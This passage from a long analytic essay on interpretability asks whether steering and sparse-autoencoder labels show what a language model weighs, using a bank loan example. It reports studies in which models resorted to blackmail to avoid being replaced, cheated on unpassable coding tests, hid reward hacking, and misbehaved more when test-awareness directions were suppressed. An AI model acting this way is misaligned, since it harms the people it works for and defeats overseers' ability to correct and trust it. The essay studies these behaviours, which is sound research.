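Some features have no pattern, and others have such arbitrary gaps that an accurate label would be a list of exceptions. Better labels cannot fix either problem, or make a feature recur when someone retrains the SAE. They can still describe the inputs that activate a feature better than its effect on the output. When He and colleagues scored the two separately at five depths in Gemma 2 9B, the labels remained good at identifying the inputs towards the end of the network but became steadily worse at describing the effect.

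## Whether interventions show that the labelled content does the work

A label usually describes the text that activates a feature. To explain why a model refused a loan, a bank also needs to know how the feature affects the output, which researchers usually test by steering. Suppose they add a "loan risk" direction to a language model's activations, and the model starts refusing applicants it had approved. The model might now represent these applicants as risky and refuse them for that reason. But the same refusals could occur if the direction made the model more likely to say no in general, or if the addition was large enough to disrupt the rest of the assessment.

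### Steering with "desperate" and "calm"

Anthropic has run experiments of this kind on directions named for emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with 171 emotion words. For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories about a character with that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should be apparent. The direction for "desperate" was then

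average activation on "desperate" stories − average activation across all the emotions.

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being about a character. The researchers also removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral texts, because these could reflect something other than emotion.

The resulting vectors fit their labels fairly well. The "desperate" vector promotes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, and the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000. The "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers although the user still sounded cheerful, so it was responding to the danger and not to a frightened tone.

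The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. They steered with one vector at a time on the words describing half of the activities and kept the other half as a control. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, these changes would move the model's chance of choosing an activity over an equally rated one from 50% to 77% and 15%, respectively.

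They tested 35 vectors this way. The effect of steering with a vector correlated strongly (0.85) with how well its activity had predicted the model's preferences without steering. That is better evidence than one successful example. However, the added vectors were half as long as an average activation. When Anthropic later steered Mythos Preview, it could use a strength of only about 0.1 before outputs became strange. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Mythos vectors were added to every layer and these only to the middle ones. But a forced choice between two options would not reveal much of the damage that strong steering can do.

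In the best-known experiment, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. In a shorter account, also titled *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic reports that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%.

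Adding the "desperate" vector also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks it could not complete honestly, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less often. In one task, the model had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The tests happened to use lists for which a shortcut worked, so the model could pass by using it.

Without steering, the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the shortcut passed the tests. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Mythos Preview. In the blackmail scenario, the vector was active while the model read the executive's messages begging a colleague to keep quiet, and again when the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left.

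Other results were less straightforward. Adding a moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail. Subtracting "calm" increased cheating, with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical.

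It is unclear how far these effects extend to other models. *Gemotions*, an informal replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, found blackmail in 86% of unsteered runs, 89% with "desperate" added, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with "calm" added. The changes are in the expected directions, but with 100 runs per condition, gaps of three to five points could easily arise by chance. Steering towards calm may also not always improve a model's behaviour. akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning* describes an Anthropic finding that steering Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" shortened its deliberation and led to more destructive actions.

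### What the emotion names imply

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Sonnet 4.5 has "functional emotions". They use the term for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on how people act under the influence of an emotion, and that arise from representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that the model feels anything, and they did not find a lasting emotional state in its activations. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, which may be the user's or a story character's.

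The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think the term "functional emotions" is still too strong. They argue that emotions have two functions, interpreting a situation and reorganising how a person responds to it. When a person is frightened, for example, their attention narrows, they make decisions faster, and their body prepares to act. They think the vectors only partly serve the first function. Brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent signature for each human emotion, so Goldenberg and Gross think a consistent "fear" vector looks more like the concept of fear than like fear itself.

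This comparison with the brain is not very convincing, because Goldenberg and Gross also accept that a crowd can have emotions. If something as unlike a brain as a crowd can have emotions, it's hard to see why emotions couldn't have a consistent signature in a network.

Their argument about the second job is more relevant to what a model considers. They say that steering changes what the model writes without any sustained change in how it weights incoming information, partly because the network's computations have a fixed structure. But even with a fixed structure, a language model's attention depends on its activations, so a vector added in the middle layers could change which parts of the text the later layers use. Blackmail rates measure only the final choice, so they can't show whether that happened.

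### Desperation as a consideration or a condition

A loan officer desperate to meet her lending target might treat the target as a reason to approve a loan. Her desperation might also make her careless about risk, without her counting it in the loan's favour. In that case her desperation, like the tiredness of the officer who refused a loan at six in the evening, affects how she weighs other things.

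These possibilities can produce different decisions. Suppose the toy loan model refuses two applicants, each with a margin of −0.4. The first has an income value of 1 and a risk value of 1.6, and the second has an income value of −2 and a risk value of 0. If desperation adds 1 to every margin, both margins rise to 0.6 and the model approves both. If desperation instead halves the weight on risk, the first applicant's margin rises to 0.8 but the second's stays at −0.4, so the model approves only the first.

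Researchers could run a similar test on blackmail by varying the reasons against it, such as the harm to the executive's children, with and without steering. If those reasons affect the model's decision less when the "desperate" vector is added, the vector changes how the model weighs them. If every scenario shifts by the same amount, the result is harder to interpret, because a mood can also push all decisions one way.

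The existing evidence fits better with desperation being a condition than a consideration. The same vector increases both blackmail and cheating, which have little in common except pressure, and it can do so without any sign of desperation in the model's reasoning. The considerations in the blackmail scenario are more plausibly the coming replacement and the short time left. Desperation is not information about either of these, just as the officer's tiredness was not information about the applicant. There is good evidence that desperation made blackmail more likely in this early version of Sonnet 4.5, but not that the model weighed its desperation and chose blackmail.

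### Harmfulness and refusal

Because chatbots refuse many harmful requests, a direction that increases refusals might represent harm or only the refusal itself. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), found a way to distinguish the two in versions of Llama and Qwen.

One study compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction and again after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. It used harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted for reference, then examined the model's mistakes. At the end of the instruction, the activations for harmful requests that the model went on to accept still resembled those for other harmful requests. After the formatting tokens, they resembled those for other requests that the model accepted. So the activations reflected harmfulness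 at the first point and the coming response at the second.

The researchers computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless instructions from the average at the end of harmful ones. Steering with either this direction or a refusal direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals cannot distinguish the two. The researchers therefore added a question to each request, telling the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

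This test works because the added question reverses the usual connection between harm and saying no. A direction that only made negative answers more likely would favour "No", while one that made the model treat the request as harmful should favour "Certainly". The bank could run the same test by asking its model whether an applicant is likely to default. Adding the "loan risk" direction should produce "Yes" if it represents risk, and "No" or no change if it represents refusal.

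A reader of the researchers' online post, also called *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, objected to the name "refusal" because a model that answers "No" to the question hasn't refused to answer it. The researchers replied that "refusal" describes what the direction does, and that it may work in a shallow way by making refusal words more likely. The objection to the name is fair, but it doesn't weaken the evidence for the harmfulness direction.

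Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, reduced the refusal signal while leaving much of the harmfulness signal in place. A model can therefore represent harm and still comply. Something in the prompt may have outweighed the harm, or the jailbreak may have broken the connection between harm and refusal. To find out which, researchers would have to increase the harm and see whether the model eventually refuses. The study separates a possible consideration, harm, from the disposition to refuse that it normally triggers, but it does not show that the models weigh harm against anything.

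### Why a feature's effects can differ from its triggers

The harmfulness direction makes a model refuse rather than write about harm. In general, what a feature responds to can differ from what it does to the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* gives two examples from Gemma 2. One early feature is active on the word "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as though continuing from "primary", instead of writing "primary" itself. A later feature does not respond to words about hair, but amplifying it by the right amount made the model describe a girl whose hair was a mess.

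The study gave 100 randomly chosen features from each layer an input score and an output score, and few features scored highly on both. Features with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the network, and those with high output scores were mostly in the last third. Many features in the middle layers scored low on both. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, while discarding the same number at random made no significant difference.

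The study counts steering as successful when words associated with a feature appear in the text. That suits someone who wants a model to write about hair, but it's a poor test of whether the model considered something. A risk feature in a loan model should lead to refusals or requests for documents, not more sentences containing the word "risk". So a gap between what activates a feature and what it makes the model write isn't evidence against the label, but the label still needs separate evidence about the feature's effects.

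A feature can also have different effects in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed single features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B and measured how the scores for every possible next token changed. They did this in up to 64 contexts per feature and compared the changes. If a feature always promotes the same words, the changes should all point in the same direction.

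Almost none of the features the researchers studied had effects that consistently pointed one way. Among the features selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in, about 10,600 had enough data, and only 25 of those had a consistent direction. About 19% had effects that varied along just a few directions. Of the 239 features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a rule stated there, only three had a consistent direction.

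Removing nine of these features together still cut accuracy from 100% to 18% in a task where the model had to learn which words went with which label. Removing nine others that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 94% on average. The features' effects probably vary because each feature applies the same operation to different content in different prompts. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

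The study covers one layer of a small model, and many of the features had no pattern the researchers could classify. Even so, it shows why the size of a steering effect is weak evidence of a feature's content. A correct label should help researchers predict the effect of steering in each context, such as whether a chatbot that represents missed payments will refuse the loan or ask for documents.

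### Suppressing the representation of being tested

Developers also use steering to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes making directions from pairs of sentences, one describing the assistant as undergoing a test and the other describing it as talking to a user. Anthropic also used SAE features, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". It then suppressed these directions in scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct.

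In one scenario, the model, working for a company, had been leaking trade techniques to students and could delete the evidence before an inspection. Ordinarily it refused and did not mention a test. With a testing direction suppressed, it deleted the evidence without discussing whether it should. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model may have recognised the test without mentioning it, but also suggests that steering may simply have damaged the model's reasoning or made it take every action available.

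The effect depended heavily on the scenario. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, the unsteered model always mentioned that it might be in a test and never misbehaved. Suppression led to misconduct in one or a few cases. On a set of prompts about financial crime, misconduct stayed at zero. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to suppression. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that the effect of test awareness on safety differs between models.

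Anthropic compared these results with the effect of suppressing random SAE features by the same amount. In its automated audits, where another model plays out longer scenarios, suppressing the strongest testing directions increased misconduct significantly more than suppressing random features did. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic made control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving. Suppressing the testing vectors mainly made the model more willing to help people misuse it and had little effect on deception. The control vectors generally had less effect. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that awareness of being tested had so far affected Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour only modestly.

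These controls make it unlikely that the size of the disturbance alone explains the effect, but they don't establish that the directions represent testing. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction could combine awareness of testing with good behaviour, although it thinks this unlikely because the sentence pairs don't mention right or wrong. Suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content might instead make a model less wary in general, which would also lead it to go along with harmful instructions. Suppressing a feature for suspicious emails or forged documents would be a useful comparison.

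In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints, which are notes about the kinds of values a program uses, more often when it was being evaluated than in ordinary use. They then steered it with a vector made from the model before this training, and it wrote code during tests as it would in ordinary use. Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so a direction that combined test awareness with good behaviour would not explain the result.

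Even if a direction represents being tested, its role in a decision can vary. A model might treat the test as a reason to behave well, because someone will see the result. Or, as Anthropic suggests, recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles and so give them more influence. Researchers could check by telling the model that the evaluators reward obedience above everything else. If the model is trying to please them, recognising the test should now make it more willing to follow harmful orders, whereas it should still refuse if the test only reminds it of its principles.

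### What a convincing intervention needs

The size of an intervention matters because the test for weighing concerns a feature's influence at its normal values. In 2024 Anthropic found that steering features by factors between −5 and 5 left a model's abilities intact, while larger factors in either direction damaged them. But a model can keep its abilities even when steering pushes a feature to values that never occur naturally. Researchers should also test several steering strengths. Testing "anger" at only one moderate strength would have suggested that anger simply makes blackmail more likely.

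Comparing a labelled direction with random ones can rule out some explanations. In the loan model that rescales its activations, for example, a large enough addition along a direction unrelated to risk or income would lead to a refusal just as a high risk value does, so the content of the risk direction can't explain the refusal.

Random directions are often a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they barely overlap with the directions that later layers respond to. A better control is another real feature that is active about as often and as strongly. Features for related concepts are better still, such as "incomplete application", "bad news" and "refusal" when the label being tested is "loan risk".

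Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* shows why it isn't enough for chosen features to have a larger effect than random ones. Vicentino was looking for features that would help Qwen3.6-27B judge when to decline a question. Removing 200 of them had a much larger effect than removing random sets of the same size, but the answers showed that the model had started making things up. On questions about things it should have known, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to zero.

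Researchers can guard against this by stating in advance what should happen if the labelled content is responsible, and how that differs from what other explanations predict. The Texas swap did this by changing one state in a question about capitals, and Zhao and colleagues did it by reversing the meaning of "No". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which interventions often fall short. They affect unrelated behaviour, they work on some inputs but not on similar ones, or several features produce the same effect and nothing shows which is responsible. Researchers who predict only that adding "loan risk" will produce refusals might miss all three problems. They would expose at least the first by also predicting that it will raise the model's estimate of default and leave its reading of the applicant's income unchanged.

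Finally, researchers have to show that the feature has this effect when nobody steers it, because steering a feature can change behaviour that the feature does not normally influence. Anthropic checked this for an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 by collecting ten responses to each of 100 prompts that tempted the model to misbehave. Among responses that did not mention a test, the testing features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. Suppressing the features could change behaviour, but their natural variation explained little of the difference between good and bad responses.

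To test Ana's refusal, the bank should therefore start from her actual file and the value the model's "missed payments" feature took on it. Researchers could lower the feature to the value it takes on the same file with no missed payments, then measure how far the decision margin moves. If removing the missed payments from the file moves the margin by 2 but lowering the feature moves it by only 0.1, most of the influence of her missed payments doesn't pass through that feature.

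## Whether a "deception" feature concerns text, the world or the model's own conduct

Suppose the bank's model refuses Ana because of her missed payments but tells her in a letter that her income was too low. An auditor wants to know whether the model considered that the letter would mislead her, and finds that a feature labelled "deception" was active while the model wrote it.

The feature might respond to words that are common in stories of betrayal, such as "traitor" and "double-cross". It might represent the concept of deception, which a model also needs to write an honest essay on the subject. It might represent somebody else's lie, such as a borrower's false statement about her salary. Or it might represent that the model's own letter is deceptive. Only the last of these would be a consideration about what the model was doing to Ana.

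A model might represent a letter as misleading without representing the letter as its own. In a similar case, the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag. He knew that someone was making a mess, but he stopped to deal with his own bag only when he realised that he was that shopper. A language model processes other people's writing as well as its own replies, so researchers need evidence that a "deception" feature distinguishes the two.

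### Knowing about lies and telling them

Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different. The passages that activated these features support the warning. A "treacherous turns" feature was active on a complaint about companies that bring in advertising once they dominate a market, and a feature for biding one's time was active on film dialogue about revenge. The researchers also pointed out that a model might use emotion features when telling someone that it has no emotions. Similarly, a "deception" feature could be active while a model promises not to deceive anyone.

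Some of their interventions did affect the model's honesty. When they set a secrecy feature to five times its normal maximum, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. In another test they asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, though it cannot. The feature they noticed was active just before this false reply was labelled for internal conflicts and dilemmas, not deception. Setting it to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget.

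The blog essay *The Road To Honest AI* raises a related question about steering. If adding a "power-seeking" direction leads a model to say that it wants to take over the world, the direction may have made it seek power or only mention power. The essay adds that this difference may matter less once models control other systems through what they write. But an auditor who sees such a feature active in ordinary use still has to know whether it goes with seeking power or only mentioning it.

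### A game in which every model lied

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested "deception" features on lies that the models themselves told. They adapted a party game in which one player is secretly the Fascist Leader and wins by becoming president. Each model played the leader and received a transcript of the first five rounds and part of the sixth, in which the other players demanded to know whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules prohibited lying, but nobody enforced them. All 38 models lied at least once.

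The researchers then looked in Google's Gemma for features whose automatic labels mentioned deception. A feature for secrecy was reliably active, but features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies.

Gemma's lies suggest why these features stayed inactive. In one speech it claimed to be a Liberal and praised "open governance" and "transparency". A good lie reads like a sincere statement, so a feature that responds to the vocabulary of betrayal is unlikely to be active on it. The inactivity is therefore evidence against the features representing the model's own deception, but not against their representing words or stories. Alternatively, a feature for wrongful deception might stay inactive because bluffing is a legitimate part of this game.

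DeLeeuw and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B with an online dashboard from the company Goodfire, which let them turn SAE features up or down. They replaced the political parties with snails and slugs and tried more than 100 features related to deception and concealment. None of the "deception" features made the model tell the truth when turned all the way down. With the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", the model lied at the lowest and highest settings. But turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

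The banana result shows that the dashboard could control a topic. But the lie "I am a Snail" doesn't mention deception, so removing the topic of deception from the model's writing would not remove the lie.

A few interventions did affect lying. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented it, but badly damaged the model's writing. Amplifying "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that resembled public apologies. Amplifying "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. These last two effects would be hard to predict from the labels, since one label describes a type of word and the other describes people being deceived rather than people deceiving others.

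The researchers call their findings preliminary. They ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, had no computing budget and lost some of their records when a service closed. They also told the models to play "ruthlessly", so the study can't show how often models lie without encouragement. Turning down one feature at a time would not stop a lie if several others could also produce it. The study is good evidence that these labels are unreliable guides to lying, but it doesn't show that the models had no representation of their own lies.

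In a second experiment, on insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and compared overall patterns of SAE activity. These patterns separated cases in which the model made an illegal trade from cases in which it refused. But making an illegal trade is not the same as lying about it, and the features that differed most included ones labelled for quantity fields in structured data and for code that executes trades. A reply that places an order naturally contains both, so the patterns may reflect what an order looks like.

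### Concealment and confession

An informal analysis seemed to do better with another version of Llama 3.3 70B, which researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its replies and to hide that it was doing so. The analysis compared 3,573 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair concealed this objective and the other confessed to it. Of 65,536 SAE features, 43 were significantly more active on the concealing replies, even after a strict correction for the number of features tested.

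But the analysis ran each reply through the model without the conversation it came from, so the model was reading a finished text, not deceiving anyone. The difference disappeared when the measurement included the rest of the conversation. Two of the features look like features of evasive writing. One was most active on phrases such as "As an AI language model", and the other on openings that praise the user's question.

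A comparison with the original Llama, which had no objective to hide, supports this. The feature for praising the question still showed half the difference in that model (0.020 instead of 0.040). Another feature showed a difference of 0.017 in the specially trained model and almost none in the original. This second feature is more likely to track something beyond style, although it may only respond to phrases from the extra training.

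### Deception with and without instructions

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, had Llama 3.1 70B write its own deceptive replies and didn't rely on SAE labels. Each prompt contained a fact and a user's question about it. One set of prompts included an instruction to be honest or to deceive. Another had no such instruction but described a scenario that gave the model a motive to deceive, and a second model judged whether the reply was deceptive.

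A probe trained on the model's activations during replies given without an instruction to deceive was 98% accurate on replies given with one. It can't have been detecting only such an instruction, because its training examples contained none. Probes trained on instructed deception were at most 89% accurate on uninstructed deception, and did no better than chance at telling invention, omission and honesty apart.

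Luikham also computed a direction for deception in each setting by subtracting averages, as Zhao and colleagues did for harmfulness. For invented facts, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. The two directions therefore overlap, but only about a quarter of each one's squared length (0.52² ≈ 0.27) lies along the other.

Steering worked much better here than in the game. Subtracting the direction derived from instructed deception turned 97% of the uninstructed inventions into honest replies, and subtracting the one derived from uninstructed deception turned 86% into honest replies. Random directions did so for 35% on average. There were few inventions to test, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large.

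It is less clear what the probes detected. A deceptive reply contradicts or leaves out a fact in the prompt, and a probe could succeed by detecting this mismatch, which an honest mistake would also produce. The probes also barely detected uninstructed deception at the last token before the reply began, where their accuracy was 53%. Yet directions computed at that token were the best for steering. A direction can therefore control whether a model deceives even where a probe can't detect from the activations that it is about to.

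If a model treats deception as a fault in a reply, adding a direction that represents its draft as deceptive should make it correct the draft. Luikham's directions had the opposite effect. Adding the one from instructed deception raised the average score for invention on uninstructed prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100. So this direction looks more like an inclination or an instruction to deceive than a warning that the reply is deceptive. A warning could have the same effect on a model with a motive to deceive, but that explanation would need separate evidence.

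### "Deception" features and claims of experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) drew a conclusion about consciousness from "deception" labels. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, they told versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to focus on their own focusing and then asked what, if anything, the direct experience was. Depending on the model, 66% to 100% of replies reported an experience. After control prompts, such as one to write a history of the Roman Empire, every model but Claude 4 Opus almost always denied having any.

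To find out whether such claims were roleplay, the researchers gave the same prompt to Llama 3.3 70B and steered six features with labels about deception and roleplay. They could not do this to the other models, which are closed, as the post *claude and performative uncertainty* points out. They then asked Llama whether it was conscious. It said yes in 96% of trials when they suppressed two to four of the features together, and in 16% when they amplified the features instead.

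They reason that if the model's claims of experience were a performance, amplifying features for roleplay should produce more such claims. It produced fewer. Taken at face value, this suggests that the model is roleplaying when it denies experience, though they don't conclude that it is conscious. As further evidence that the features concern honesty, they cite results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama's answers were truthful 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified.

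The argument depends on the labels, because it works only if the features control whether Llama is sincere in its own replies. If they only bring up the subject of pretence, suppressing them doesn't make an answer more honest. Some of the amplified replies fit that reading. In one, Llama called itself a machine that maintains an "illusion of awareness", and in another it called its words "a fabrication of awareness". These replies mention fakery, but they describe awareness as the fake thing, which doesn't make Llama's denial of awareness a lie. One of the six labels also mentions "concealing artificial nature", but amplifying the features made Llama more likely to announce that it was a program.

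The set includes "tactical deception and misdirection methods", which DeLeeuw and colleagues also tested in the same model. In their game, Llama lied whether they turned the feature up or down. The two studies used different strengths and combinations of features, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But anyone who thinks suppressing this feature makes Llama sincere has to explain why Llama still falsely claimed to be a snail in the game when the feature was turned down.

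Developers train chatbots to say that they are not conscious, and critics offer the simpler explanation that suppressing these features may weaken that habit. Berg and colleagues anticipated this objection and steered the same features on prompts for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, which training also discourages. Suppression left the scores at or near the minimum. This is evidence that suppression does not loosen trained restrictions in general, but the features might still help keep Llama in the character of an AI assistant, which includes a standard answer about consciousness.

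Critics also object to the prompt, which told models to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations". This instruction rules out much of the language a model would normally use to describe itself as a computer program. None of the control prompts had this restriction.

Steering might also make a model more likely to say yes. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) checked for this in experiments on whether models can detect a concept that researchers have added to their activations. At the layer where this effect peaked, steering led Qwen to answer yes to absurd questions 12–16% of the time. Qwen reported added concepts 30–60% of the time, so this tendency could explain only part of the result.

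Berg and colleagues found no claims of experience when they steered the features after control prompts, so suppression can't make Llama say yes to everything. But it could still push all answers towards yes by the same amount. Suppose the chance of a yes is 1/(1 + *e*^−margin), as in the loan model, and that suppression adds 2.4 to the margin while amplification subtracts 2.4. If the self-referential prompt leaves the margin at 0.76, the chance of a yes is 96% with suppression and 16% with amplification. If a control prompt leaves the margin at −8, suppression raises the chance only to 0.4%, and 20 trials would probably produce no yes at all. Steering unrelated features by the same amount would help to test this explanation, but the paper reports no such comparison.

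The TruthfulQA result has a similar gap. It compares suppression with amplification, so the difference could come largely from amplification making Llama's answers worse. A false answer on this test may also be a mistake rather than deception, since the test doesn't establish whether Llama had learned the correct answer.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, argues that a model's statement about itself is evidence for what it reports only if the statement is about the model that produces it and depends on the state it reports. Šekrst traced denials of consciousness through the training of small open models. The denials were almost absent from the initial training text but common in the example dialogues that developers used afterwards. A trained denial is therefore no better as evidence than a trained claim of consciousness. The largest of these models had 1.4 billion parameters, so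 the results may not carry over to Llama 3.3 70B. But if suppression removes a trained denial, the answer that replaces it may be another product of training.

The same two conditions are a good standard for a "deception" feature. Its activity is evidence about the model's letter to Ana only if it concerns that letter and depends on whether the letter is deceptive.

### Words, human beliefs or facts

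Philosophers disagree about whether features in a model trained on text can be about the world or the model's own conduct. On theories that tie a feature's content to its function, the answer depends on what training rewarded.

According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 ICML paper, the initial training on text makes features represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning then redirects them towards human beliefs, as people express these in writing and in their ratings of replies. On this view, a "deception" feature would begin by representing something like "words about lying are likely here" and might end by representing "people would judge this reply deceptive". In its final form, the feature would be useful to an auditor until the model told a lie that people could not detect. It would then correctly be inactive, because nobody would judge the reply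 deceptive.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue instead that text can provide the information a state needs to be about the world, since people write about what happens. As Grindrod explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), fine-tuning could provide the required function because it trains a model to bring its replies into line with the facts. If training kept a feature because it helped the model avoid deceiving people, the feature would represent deception itself, and its failure to activate during an undetected lie would be an error.

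Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, replies that such a model only borrows its connection to the world from the people who rate it. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) likewise argues that language models can access truths about the world only through the people who supply text and feedback, and that these people can distort them. Grindrod answers part of this objection by noting that our links to many things we talk about are no more direct. Most of us, for example, know about Julius Caesar only from what others have said or written. Grindrod thinks the harder question is whether training gives a model functions directed at things in the world.

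What a "deception" feature represents probably depends on how developers train the model. Suppose raters see 100 deceptive replies, detect 90 and penalise only those. The penalties match "people would judge this reply deceptive" in all 100 cases, but match "this reply deceives" in only 90. A feature shaped by this training therefore more plausibly represents whether people would judge a reply deceptive, just as a loan model trained to copy loan officers would represent how likely an officer was to refuse. But if a model reports that its code passed every test, and a program checks the report against the test results, no rater's belief affects the reward, so the ICML paper's argument is much weaker.

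Some facts about a model's own conduct are also easier to represent than facts about distant places. The model has both the letter to Ana and her file as text, so a feature could represent the contradiction between them even if nothing in the model could represent Ana herself. But the letter deceives Ana only if it leads her to believe something false, and her beliefs are not in the file.

According to structural theories, a feature could also represent the world through its relations to other features. The directions for lies, bluffs, jokes and honest mistakes, for example, might be arranged in a way that reflects how these acts are related. Williams argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) that the model must also use this correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task. This requirement matters for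 deception because the arrangement could equally mirror how people write about lies and jokes. Williams considers it a serious possibility that models trained only on text represent the world, while Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for this is already strong. An auditor could accept either conclusion and still not know what a particular "deception" feature represents.

### Experiments that could separate the readings

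Researchers could start by inserting words such as "traitor" into honest replies, as Ma and colleagues did with words typical of reasoning. A feature that becomes active on these replies probably responds to vocabulary. A more informative experiment would keep the words the same and change the facts. The sentence "We refused your application because your income was too low" can be true, deceptive or mistaken, depending on the case. The table shows when a feature should be active on this sentence if it concerns text, the world or the model's own conduct.

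| Situation | A false statement | Anyone's deception | The model's own deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes it, and income was the reason | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| The model writes it, knowing that missed payments were the reason | Active | Active | Active |
| The model writes it because the file gives the wrong reason | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| The model reads it in a clerk's letter, and the clerk knew that missed payments were the reason | Active | Active | Inactive |

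A feature that represents the sentence's wording would respond the same way to all four. To keep the sentence identical, researchers would have to supply it as the start of the model's reply, and the model might not represent words it didn't generate as its own. They should repeat the test with replies the model generates entirely itself.

To separate deception from human judgements about it, researchers need examples that raters misjudge, including both lies they believe and truths they take for lies. They could train two copies of a model, penalising one for replies that raters think are deceptive and the other for replies that a reliable check shows to be deceptive. If the feature matches the raters' judgements in the first copy and actual deception in the second, the source of the training signal matters as much as the ICML paper suggests.

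In another experiment, based on Williams's condition, researchers could give a model a witness's false statement and swap the directions for "lie" and "honest mistake". If the model then treats a lying witness as misinformed, and relies on her other statements accordingly, it is using the relation between the two directions for a task where the difference between lying and being mistaken matters.

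Finally, researchers could increase the feature's activation while the model drafts its letter to Ana. If the feature concerns the topic of deception, the letter should start to mention lies or tricks. If it is an inclination to deceive, the model should make more things up. If it represents the letter as deceptive, and the model treats that as a reason not to send it, the model should correct the reason it gives her.

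## Whether a model can encode a factor in a loan decision without weighing it

Ana might also ask whether her race counted against her. The bank would then have to show that race did not affect the decision, which is harder than showing that a factor did. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), researchers at the Bank of England, studied such a case in a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. Their model approved applicants with Black-associated and White-associated names at almost the same rate. But its activations differed between the two groups, and adding a large multiple of that difference to the activations reversed its decisions.

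### Equal approval rates

Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's price), but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. They prompted Google's Gemma-3-12B, an open model with 48 layers, to answer A to approve an application or B to deny it. The model's decision margin was the score it gave A minus the score it gave B.

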